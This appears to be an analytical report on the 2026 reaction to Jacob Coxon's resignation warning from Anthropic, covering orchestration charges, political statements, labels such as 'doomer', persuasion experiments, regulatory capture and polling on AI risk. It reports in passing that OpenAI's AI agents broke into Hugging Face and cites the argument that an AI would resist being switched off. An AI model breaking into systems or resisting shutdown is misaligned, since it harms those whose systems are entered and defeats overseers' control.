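Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the reach of Coxon's posts at more than 100 million overnight. Other counts rose from 142 million after about 36 hours to 173 million by 25 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. X counts a view each time it displays a post, even to the same person, so these figures overstate the number of people reached, but the gap between Coxon's figures and the others is far too wide for repeat views to explain.

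Seniority does not explain it either. Leike had been a research leader, while Axios' *The AI twilight zone* noted that Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. It added that Amodei and others had been giving Axios reporters similar warnings for years.

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, the two highest rungs of the ladder. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for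 an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Andy Burnham spoke of "risks to national security" at Prime Minister's Questions.

Many of these proposals predated Coxon's posts, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest. Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Lieu renewed an existing campaign for a "kill switch" that could shut down dangerous AI. The posts gave both politicians an occasion to promote these ideas, and probably an audience for them.

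Lichtenberg and Axios both described the reaction as bipartisan. Concern about AI's risks was partly bipartisan, but Cruz is the only Republican either of them quotes on the subject, and most of the dozens of members of Congress who demanded action were Democrats. Cruz also did not specify what guardrails he wanted. A Republican could now call AI frightening without seeming eccentric, but only a Republican vote for a particular rule would show that acting on that fear had also become politically safe.

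### The charge of orchestration

The researcher Parker Thayer described Coxon's posts as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk agreed, writing that someone had been preparing for this "psy op" for a long time and that Coxon "was just the match that lit the fire".

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out Thayer's evidence. Accounts belonging to people who warn of AI catastrophe shared the posts in the first minutes, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show them. Some of those people belong to funding networks supported by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, both of whom have invested in Anthropic. The posts also came when Sanders's bill was about to appear.

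No message or payment in this evidence shows a plan. People who worry about AI would have shared such a post at once whether or not anyone had asked them to, so the early shares hardly favour either explanation. The investments, if anything, count against Thayer's theory. A costly licensing system might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, but Coxon accused the company by name of recklessness, and Sanders wants to outlaw what Coxon accused it of racing to build. Coxon also told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may have given up a great deal of money.

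The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a more careful critic, accepts that Coxon was sincere. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon believed in AI doom and belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either company, and that the network helped him choose the timing and spread the news. If Goertzel is right about the history, the popular story of an engineer whose work changed his mind is wrong. Coxon's testimony would then carry less weight, because his alarm would be weaker evidence about the companies than the alarm of someone who had joined as a doubter. But his account of what his colleagues think would still stand, because they confirmed it.

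In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a student newspaper at Stanford, Wang (2026) alleges more broadly that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government slowdown through a network of charities, research groups and political committees. Such groups do exist, have a lot of money and want to persuade the public. Even Johnston (2026), a critic of the AI industry, grants this in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* But no one has proven that anyone planned Coxon's resignation or controlled what followed.

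Obsolete rejects the theory, arguing that if a covert campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. This rules out the idea that somebody simply bought the audience, but a network could still have planned the first push. A better objection is that the same network existed when Leike and Sharma resigned. It may have helped spread Coxon's posts, but it can't explain why they reached so many more people than Leike's and Sharma's did.

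The industry's allies have also run covert campaigns. Build American AI used marketing agencies that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a video about the threat from Chinese AI. Its sister organisation is a political fund to which OpenAI's president gave $25 million. Johnston found that after Coxon's resignation, accounts with ties to the industry and the White House led much of the attack on safety advocates. The attackers' arguments could still be right despite these ties, as could Coxon's despite Moskovitz's money.

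### President Trump's changing statements

The White House at first took the critics' side. Around mid-September it reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 14 September, six days after Coxon's posts, President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

Three weeks later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, around the time of the midterm elections, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of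 robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

His description of the risk changed much more than his policy did. A president can set up a task force and approve of guardrails in general without imposing any duty on companies, and his November position would fit either of the two lowest rungs of the ladder. It is also unclear why he changed his tone. He may have learned something from his officials, or his advisers may have noticed that voters were worried, and he would have given the same speeches in either case.

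In Lehman's terms, the window seems to have widened, because a senator could propose a ban on superintelligence and a president could still reject regulation in front of foreign leaders. The claim that there is no danger at all may be the one position that has become harder to hold, since Trump himself did not repeat it in November. This inference is weak because it relies on a few remarks by one man who often changes his mind.

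### Why did this warning spread?

Coxon's message was close to Leike's, but it drew a different response. Lichtenberg offers two explanations: the public had already turned against the industry's data centres, and a cascade can start almost by accident. The break-in and the support of Coxon's colleagues are also plausible causes.

The trouble is that several things changed at about the same time.

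| Warning | Views on X | Had AI agents already broken into a company? | Did most Americans oppose data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | Not yet an issue |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | No | Opinion was just turning |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 100 million | Yes | Yes |

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, use large amounts of electricity. Three pollsters or trackers found American opinion on them moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By the time of Coxon's resignation, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth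 about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it.

This backlash probably made it safer for politicians in both parties to criticise AI companies, but it does less to explain what they said. They talked about machines that escape control. If anger about electricity had been driving the reaction, they would have talked about bills and land. Sanders is a partial exception, because he connected the two issues.

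The break-in fits what people said in response much better. When Leike complained about priorities inside one company, listeners had to imagine the consequences. By September they had an example, and OpenAI had admitted only two weeks earlier that it had missed the signs. But the break-in alone did not produce this response, since in late July Platformer was complaining that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what had happened.

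Early support from insiders also mattered. Companies usually dismiss a former employee as disgruntled or misinformed, but Hubinger's reply within hours made that almost impossible. The support could also have encouraged others at Anthropic to speak, since anyone waiting for two or three colleagues to go first would have seen that happen by the next morning.

The employees' letter of July helps test all three explanations. It appeared after the break-in, when most Americans already opposed data centres, and more than 1,100 insiders had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Lichtenberg, it still caused nothing like the same political reaction, so these conditions together were not enough. Any of several differences may explain the stronger reaction to Coxon's resignation. The letter used language that a committee could accept, whereas Coxon said that two companies were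 gambling with people's lives and gave up his job and his shares to say it. An individual with a story is also easier to report on than a list of names, and the election was eight weeks away when he resigned.

Or nothing important did. Suppose that 10,000 people see a post at first, and that each round of viewers leads to *r* times as many new viewers in the next. If *r* is below 1, the total audience is

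10,000 / (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.99, the post reaches 1 million people, about as many as Sharma's, and with *r* at 0.9999 it reaches 100 million. People need to share it only 1% more often for its audience to grow a hundredfold. Real posts do not spread so neatly, but the example shows how a small difference, perhaps a lucky early share by a popular account, can have an enormous effect on reach.

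Chance is therefore a good explanation for how many views Coxon's posts got, but a poor one for why Cruz asked for guardrails and Lieu revived his bill. A viral post about something else would not have prompted either response. They responded because Washington had spent seven weeks hearing about OpenAI's agents, and because attacking the industry had become popular. If Coxon's posts had stopped at 1 million views, another event might well have prompted similar statements from them before the election, though perhaps not all in the same two days.

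## How are "doomer", "decel" and "accelerationist" used to dismiss arguments?

After Jacob Coxon resigned, his supporters and critics argued about one another almost as much as about AI. Online debate about extinction had turned tribal well before then, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling. Such labels can be accurate, but they also let a speaker reject a claim without saying what is wrong with it.

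### Three claims behind one word

People use "doomer" for anyone who thinks extinction by AI is likely enough to guard against, probable, or nearly certain, though each of these claims needs a different answer. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, applies "prophets of doom" just as widely, quoting both Evan Hubinger's estimate and a Stop AI poster.

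| Claim about extinction | Example | What a critic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Possible enough to guard against | Hubinger: above 10% within a decade | The chance is tiny, or guarding against it costs too much |
| Probable | Sam Altman in 2015: AI will "most likely" end the world | Survival is more likely than not |
| Nearly certain | Stop AI's poster: "AI WILL KILL US ALL" | There is at least one realistic way for things to go well |

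A critic can answer the poster by describing a realistic way for people to keep control of AI, but Hubinger could accept that description and still put the odds of extinction above 10%.

Some estimates that sound like predictions of extinction also cover other outcomes. Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year. That figure includes death, enslavement and living through a major war.

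In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and puts the blogger Scott Alexander on the doom side. Alexander helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity, and has put the probability of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Both figures make survival more likely than extinction, and he gave the higher one in an essay on why he was not as much of a doomer as some people. Even people who worry about AI disagree about who counts as a doomer, and some reserve the word for those who put the probability of catastrophe above 80%.

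### Where the words came from and who accepts them

"Doomer" predates the AI debate. In the 2000s it meant someone who expected civilisation to collapse as cheap oil ran out, and around 2018 it became the name of a gloomy young man in internet cartoons. "Decel" came out of effective accelerationism as a word for the movement's opponents, and it sounds like "incel", an insult for resentful single men. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularised "accelerationism" around 2010 as a critical name for the idea that the way out of capitalism is to speed it up. Terrorism researchers use the same word for neo-Nazis who want to hasten the collapse of society, so it can sound more sinister than its users in Silicon Valley intend.

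Accelerationists mostly accept their label, but safety advocates rarely accept theirs. The founders of e/acc put the word in their movement's name, and Marc Andreessen professes a belief in accelerationism in his manifesto. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* says that people sometimes call their own views "doomerism", but it also quotes Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area and had never heard any of them call themselves doomers. Brian Green, a technology ethicist, told TechTarget that the word is "basically a group signifier" that marks the speaker as a member of e/acc. By 2026 the word no longer reliably showed this, since AFP used "doomers" as a heading in a who's who for newspaper readers.

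People who use "doomer" can reply that they need some name for a movement that spends a lot of money on a political programme. "AI safety" is too broad, because it also covers work such as stopping chatbots from insulting customers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few others adopted it. The need for a name is a fair reason to use a short word, but a weaker reason to choose one that implies despair.

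### Ways to dismiss a person

In spring 2023 Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, asked whether he was a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over but feared that AI-written misinformation would undermine democracy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt answered in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction and wants AI stopped. Doomers, by this definition, also believe that only a chosen few can stop it, ask frightened people for money and ignore trade-offs. Weiss-Blatt concluded that Marcus was not a doomer, but that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology, met every criterion.

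None of these criteria mentions a probability. Several are verdicts on the quality of a person's argument, so anyone who applies the definition has already decided that the argument fails. Weiss-Blatt also applied it loosely. Altman comes first in the article's list of influential doomers, though he was building AI as fast as he could and so did not want it stopped. The article's evidence included his remark that AI was "potentially very good, potentially very terrible". That is not a prediction of doom, and listing him with Yudkowsky treats a moderate statement as an extreme one.

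The reference to science fiction attributes a belief to the habits of the person who holds it. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) attributes the belief to money instead, promising in the subtitle to reveal a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Either explanation may be right about some people, but neither shows that the belief is false. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could make them possible.

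Yann LeCun said AI doomism was "quickly becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", as quoted by Techdirt. The comparison has some basis, since both predict the end of the world and attract small, intense communities. One test is whether believers change their predictions when the evidence changes. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", does revise its forecasts in public. Its prediction of extinction is harder to test, because nobody would be left to confirm it, and if extinction doesn't happen in the expected year, the project can choose a later one.

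Writers can also use a label to connect a belief to a party their readers dislike. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, the conservative columnist David Strom (2026) writes that Democrats have joined the "Doomer bandwagon" because they want to decide what AI presents as reality. Strom also thinks AI is dangerous, and warns that it could give governments totalitarian control over information, but he gives his readers a partisan reason to distrust people who fear a different danger. A Republican who shares their fear, as Senator Ted Cruz seems to, then has to explain why he agrees with Democrats.

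### Labels for the other side

Safety advocates and their allies have insults of their own, such as "denier". *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) appeared in *The Nation* six days after Coxon's resignation. "Denier" usually describes someone who denies the Holocaust or rejects climate science, where the evidence is overwhelming. The word would suit someone who insisted that OpenAI's agents never broke into Hugging Face, but not someone who accepts that they did and puts the chance of extinction at 1%, because extinction has not happened and experts disagree about how likely it is.

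"Accelerationist", like "doomer", can make a moderate sound like an extremist. Kaplan told TechTarget that the accelerationist response is to build AI as quickly as possible, even if it wipes out humanity, because intelligence itself will advance. Jezos and bayeslord wrote something close to that, but Andreessen rejects it. Matthew Yglesias argues in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that only a handful of people want machines to supplant humanity, and that most other opponents of the safety camp doubt superintelligence is coming and see AI as one more product of Silicon Valley's hype. He also objects to "doomer", pointing out that nobody calls people who want to regulate power companies "electricity doomers".

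A "shill" is someone who secretly promotes a product or cause for pay. The word would accurately describe an influencer who took Build American AI's money for a video and hid the payment. It would be unfair to apply it to Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, two commentators who attacked safety advocates heavily in September 2026, because Johnston knows of no ties between either of them and the industry.

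Critics who focus on AI's present harms have a label for both camps, "TESCREAL", which Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, schools of thought that mostly concern improving humanity through technology or protecting its distant future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas share roots in 20th-century eugenics, and that followers use visions of utopia or extinction to justify dangerous projects while ignoring harm to people alive now.

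The shared history is partly real. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have both called themselves transhumanists. But the acronym suggests more unity than there is. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist". The label also tells readers little about someone's views on policy, since it covers people as far apart as Andreessen and Yudkowsky. And an origin in eugenics would not show whether AI can escape human control. Ronald Fisher, a eugenicist, developed much of modern statistics, and his methods still work.

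### Counting the attacks

Johnston tried to measure the reaction to Coxon's resignation in an analysis published in the newsletter *Model Republic* on 25 September 2026. Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted attacks on people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been in use for some time, and all rose sharply immediately after the resignation. He attributes part of the interest in METR to Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, which appeared at about the same time.

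Besides the accounts with ties to the industry and the White House, a few left-wing commentators took part because they consider safety fears industry hype.

This is good evidence that the attacks increased, but not of how common they were among critics of the safety camp, because Johnston looked for accounts that were spreading a particular story. AI tools can also misread posts, for example by counting one that quotes an insult in order to object to it. Johnston takes a side in the dispute, and he didn't do the same count for posts that call people deniers, accelerationists or shills.

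The number of attacks can jump without the debate becoming nastier if the total number of posts rises too. If these accounts wrote 100 posts a day about AI safety before the resignation and 1,000 a day afterwards, and 20% were attacks in both periods, the number of attacks would have risen from 20 to 200 a day. Coxon's posts got so much attention that almost any kind of statement about AI must have become more common that week.

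The nine categories also mix insults with arguments. "Doomer cult" is an insult, but the claim that liability law is enough is an ordinary policy position, which David Sacks has defended openly. Counting that claim as an attack makes the reaction look more personal than it was.

### Do labels change minds?

None of the experiments described here tested the word "doomer", but the closest ones tested "conspiracy theory", another phrase people use to dismiss a claim. Wood, in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected the phrase to make claims less believable. In one experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely it was that governments and other powerful groups had done various sinister things. The average rating was 2.46 out of 5 whether the questions called these claims "ideas" or "conspiracy theories". In a second experiment, 802 people read an invented news story about a Canadian political scandal.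 They rated the claims at 4.89 out of 7 when the headline mentioned "corruption allegations" and 4.81 when it mentioned "conspiracy theories", a difference small enough to be chance.

*Is the label 'conspiracy theory' a cause or a consequence of disbelief* (2021) again found no effect of the label on belief among 170 people. It also raises the possibility that people apply the label to claims they already disbelieve. If "doomer" works the same way, its spread would reflect how many people reject the warnings without causing them to. BPS's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing* reports that the label did not make statements seem more controversial either.

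Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023), in *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?*, found that harsher wording reduced support for a claim. They asked 1,000 Americans whether Lee Harvey Oswald had help in killing President Kennedy. The share who strongly supported the idea was 47.8% when the question did not mention conspiracy theories, 51.4% when it described the "conspiracy theory" as justified, and 29.6% when it described the idea as an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory".

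Unlike the other versions, the harsh one also told people that the belief was unjustified, which is a claim about the evidence. It also reversed the question, so that agreeing with the statement meant rejecting the conspiracy. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, so the reversal alone could have produced part of the drop.

Specific accusations seem to do more damage than general insults. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) presented 439 students with scientific claims, some followed by an attack on the research or the researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, such as one that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of cancer, so the students had no earlier opinions to defend.

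| Attack | Average change in attitude, on a six-point scale |
|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 |
| The researcher faked data in this study | −0.70 |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | −0.79 |
| The researcher had a financial interest, such as pay from the product's maker | −0.59 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 |
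| Colleagues consider the researcher sloppy | −0.15 |

The last two changes had no detectable effect. The other four did not differ reliably from one another, so a charge about money did about as much harm as a real flaw in the research. Saying that Dustin Moskovitz's money is behind a warning is therefore probably more effective than "doomer" on its own, since it is more like saying that the foot powder's maker paid the researcher, while "doomer" is more like calling the researcher sloppy.

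An accusation of party bias can also weaken an argument. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT. Each participant held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the chatbot tried to change it. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, beside a picture of Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Without the warning, 34.4% of participants gave up their view entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read it. Participants who read the warning also wrote more and argued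 back more.

This is at most an analogy for calling safety advocates "woke". The participants were judging a chatbot, not a scientist who had given up a job. The warning also made a specific claim about the chatbot's training, whereas "woke" or "doomer" may come with no claim. The researchers measured opinions straight after one conversation, while people hear political labels for years. Even with the warning, the chatbot kept 72% of its persuasive effect.

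People can also think less of a source and still follow its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings that the chatbot was flattering its users made it seem less objective but did little to reduce its influence.

All these experiments measured what people privately thought or told a researcher. Dentith and colleagues point out that a label can lower someone's standing without changing anyone's beliefs. A congressional aide may find a warning about AI convincing but keep quiet for fear that colleagues will call him a doomer. Anonymous surveys would miss this effect, which matters most for the Overton window. A better test would be to tell half of a group of staff that a proposal's opponents call its supporters doomers, then ask the whole group to sign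 their names to the proposal.

### When it is fair to ask about motives

A speaker's motives matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Barnes and colleagues note that an attack on a person is not always a fallacy, because misconduct or a conflict of interest can be relevant to a scientist's claim. Hubinger's 10% is testimony, and outsiders can't check how he arrived at it, so it is reasonable to ask who employs him and what he would gain if they believed him. A motive would be a reason to discount the figure, but not to believe the opposite. By contrast, anyone can examine the argument that an AI would resist being switched off because it could then make no more paperclips, and its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it.

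A forecaster's record also helps readers decide how much to trust the next forecast. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in October 2026, Alexander (2026) accused Pinker of personal attacks, which Pinker denied. Alexander promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replied that each version of GPT had been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody had given a good reason for this to stop at the human level. Readers can judge that exchange without knowing anything about either man. Alexander also recalled that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add two and one, which GPT-4 soon did. This point is personal but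 fair, because it bears on how far to trust Pinker's judgement of what AI can't do. "AI 2027" can fairly be judged by its forecasters' records too.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One way is through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires outside testing that costs $5 million a year. A company that makes $20 billion a year in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on the tests, while a start-up that makes $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless. But if the law covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, as California's SB 1047 did, the start-up would pay nothing.

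The charge of regulatory capture is a serious argument about how a rule should be designed, but a poor one about whether AI is dangerous. OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face even if every executive who warned about AI were trying to crush smaller rivals. A rule that helps large companies can also be worth having. Requiring drug trials favours big pharmaceutical firms, but it also keeps harmful drugs off the market.

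Strom claims that OpenAI and Anthropic face financial ruin and want a cartel that makes them "too big to fail", while Democrats gain control over what AI tells people. But the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed concern catastrophic risks, not a chatbot's political opinions. If the whole industry wanted a cartel, it should have supported binding rules, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The suspicion fits Anthropic better, since it supports testing that it can easily afford. That is a reason to give Amodei's endorsement little weight and to ask which companies the law would cover and who would choose and pay the examiners.

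### The distraction argument

Present-harms critics accuse the same executives of wanting less regulation. They argue that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and distracts from what the companies are already doing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story the industry itself imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are expected to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

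Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, develop the charge using the theory of moral panics, in which public outrage about a supposed threat far exceeds the harm it does. In the classic theory, politicians and other public figures stir up fear of a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic about AI is inverted, because the people who sell AI promote fear of it. They also argue that "AI" is not one thing, and that treating it as a single menacing agent hides the people and companies responsible.

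Their point about responsibility is good, because a headline about rogue agents can make readers forget who left the test running. But their account of where the fear comes from is incomplete, since Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before OpenAI existed.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion:

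1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate the debate, helps companies frame it around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues examine them. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did soar to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. As for laws, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophes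 and signed others about deepfakes, while President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They also question the second premise, because attention to one subject does not always reduce attention to another. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some distraction. Their examples show that politicians can work on both kinds of harm, but not how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The argument depends on that comparison, and experiments are better suited to testing it than a list of laws.

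Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. By the standard that applies to executives, his job is a reason to check whether the authors chose convenient examples, but not to reject their reasoning. Both sides can cite later events. Opposition to data centres, one of the harms Lennard says the public is being asked to ignore, was strong when Coxon's warning spread, but most of the politicians who responded to the warning did not mention data centres.

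Even a sound version of the distraction argument would be about what people should discuss, not how likely extinction is. Someone could think that newspapers write too much about extinction and too little about surveillance, and still consider extinction as likely as Hubinger does.

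## Is the public splitting, and is AI becoming a party question?

Few Americans argue about AI in public, so insults on X are a poor guide to what most people think. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### A gap that opened from one side

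Liberals' concern rose by 19 percentage points, while conservatives' fell by one, too little to count as a change. This is partisan sorting rather than issue polarisation, because the two groups did not move in opposite directions.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. In a poll of 1,100 people with a margin of error of 3.8 points, a group of 330 has a margin of about 7 points, and a change between two such groups has a margin of about 10. The rise among liberals is nearly twice that. Given these margins, conservatives' actual concern could have risen or fallen by several points.

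Part of the gap could come from worried people starting to call themselves liberals. But if many worried conservatives had done so, the remaining conservatives would have been less worried as a group, and they were not. Worried moderates could have switched instead, though a 19-point rise would require a great many of them. Most of the change probably came from liberals changing their minds.

Some of the shift in public opinion may predate the incidents of 2026. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. The share was 45% in a poll that YouGov (2026) finished on 2 April, eight days before the firebombing at Sam Altman's home. In a YouGov poll a few weeks earlier, which asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the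 human race.

Nobody has shown why liberals moved, but the politics of 2025 offer a plausible reason. The Trump administration championed rapid AI development, and Democrats may have come to see the industry as an ally of a president they oppose. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks companies by reputation, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). People who distrust a company may find it easier to believe the worst about its products.

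Other worries about AI may also have contributed to this one. In summer 2026, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the environment, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. A liberal who dislikes AI because of its electricity use may give a more negative answer to any question about AI.

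It is less clear that Republicans have warmed to AI. In the Harris poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. But people are poor judges of how their own views have changed, as the death penalty experiments showed. Gallup (2026) compared answers from successive years and found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen the most, from 41% to 35%. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that in every party group, more people expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it.

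### One gap, two headlines

Two polls from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI divides the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in September, which suggests a partisan divide. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a research analyst at the center says that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue". In the center's poll that spring, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

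The gap between the parties is 24 points in both polls. In the Annenberg survey both parties' figures are above 50%, so the center could report a bipartisan majority, while in the YouGov poll only the Democrats' figure is. A senator counting votes for a bill would care most whether majorities in both parties want more regulation, but the size of the gap matters more for judging whether opinion follows party.

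Annenberg also described AI regulation as less polarised than other issues, but the partisan gap it found was still large. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. This was the smallest gap of the eight, but those on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points larger.

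Answers to questions about what the government has done also reflect what people think of the government. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% of Democrats. Republicans have not usually trusted federal regulators more than Democrats have, so this probably reflects who was president. Some Democrats who say the government has done "too little" may also be expressing dislike of Trump, and the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

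### How many Americans fear extinction?

Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary even more widely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's spring figure was 45%. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

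These three results are compatible because the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, YouGov asked about the possibility that it "will cause the end of the human race", and Jain's figure is for people who thought extinction likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably be concerned about it and still call it unlikely.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. One person may mean that extinction would be terrible, while another means that it might well happen, so two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% could give opposite answers. People also readily agree that something could end humanity. In an earlier YouGov poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, 62% an act of God, 44% AI and 25% an alien invasion.

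The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's spring poll, 18% chose "not sure", while Quinnipiac recorded about 2% without an answer. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split like everyone else, 54% would have been concerned instead of 45%. That accounts for about a third of the difference from Quinnipiac. The different wording and the events of the summer may explain the rest.

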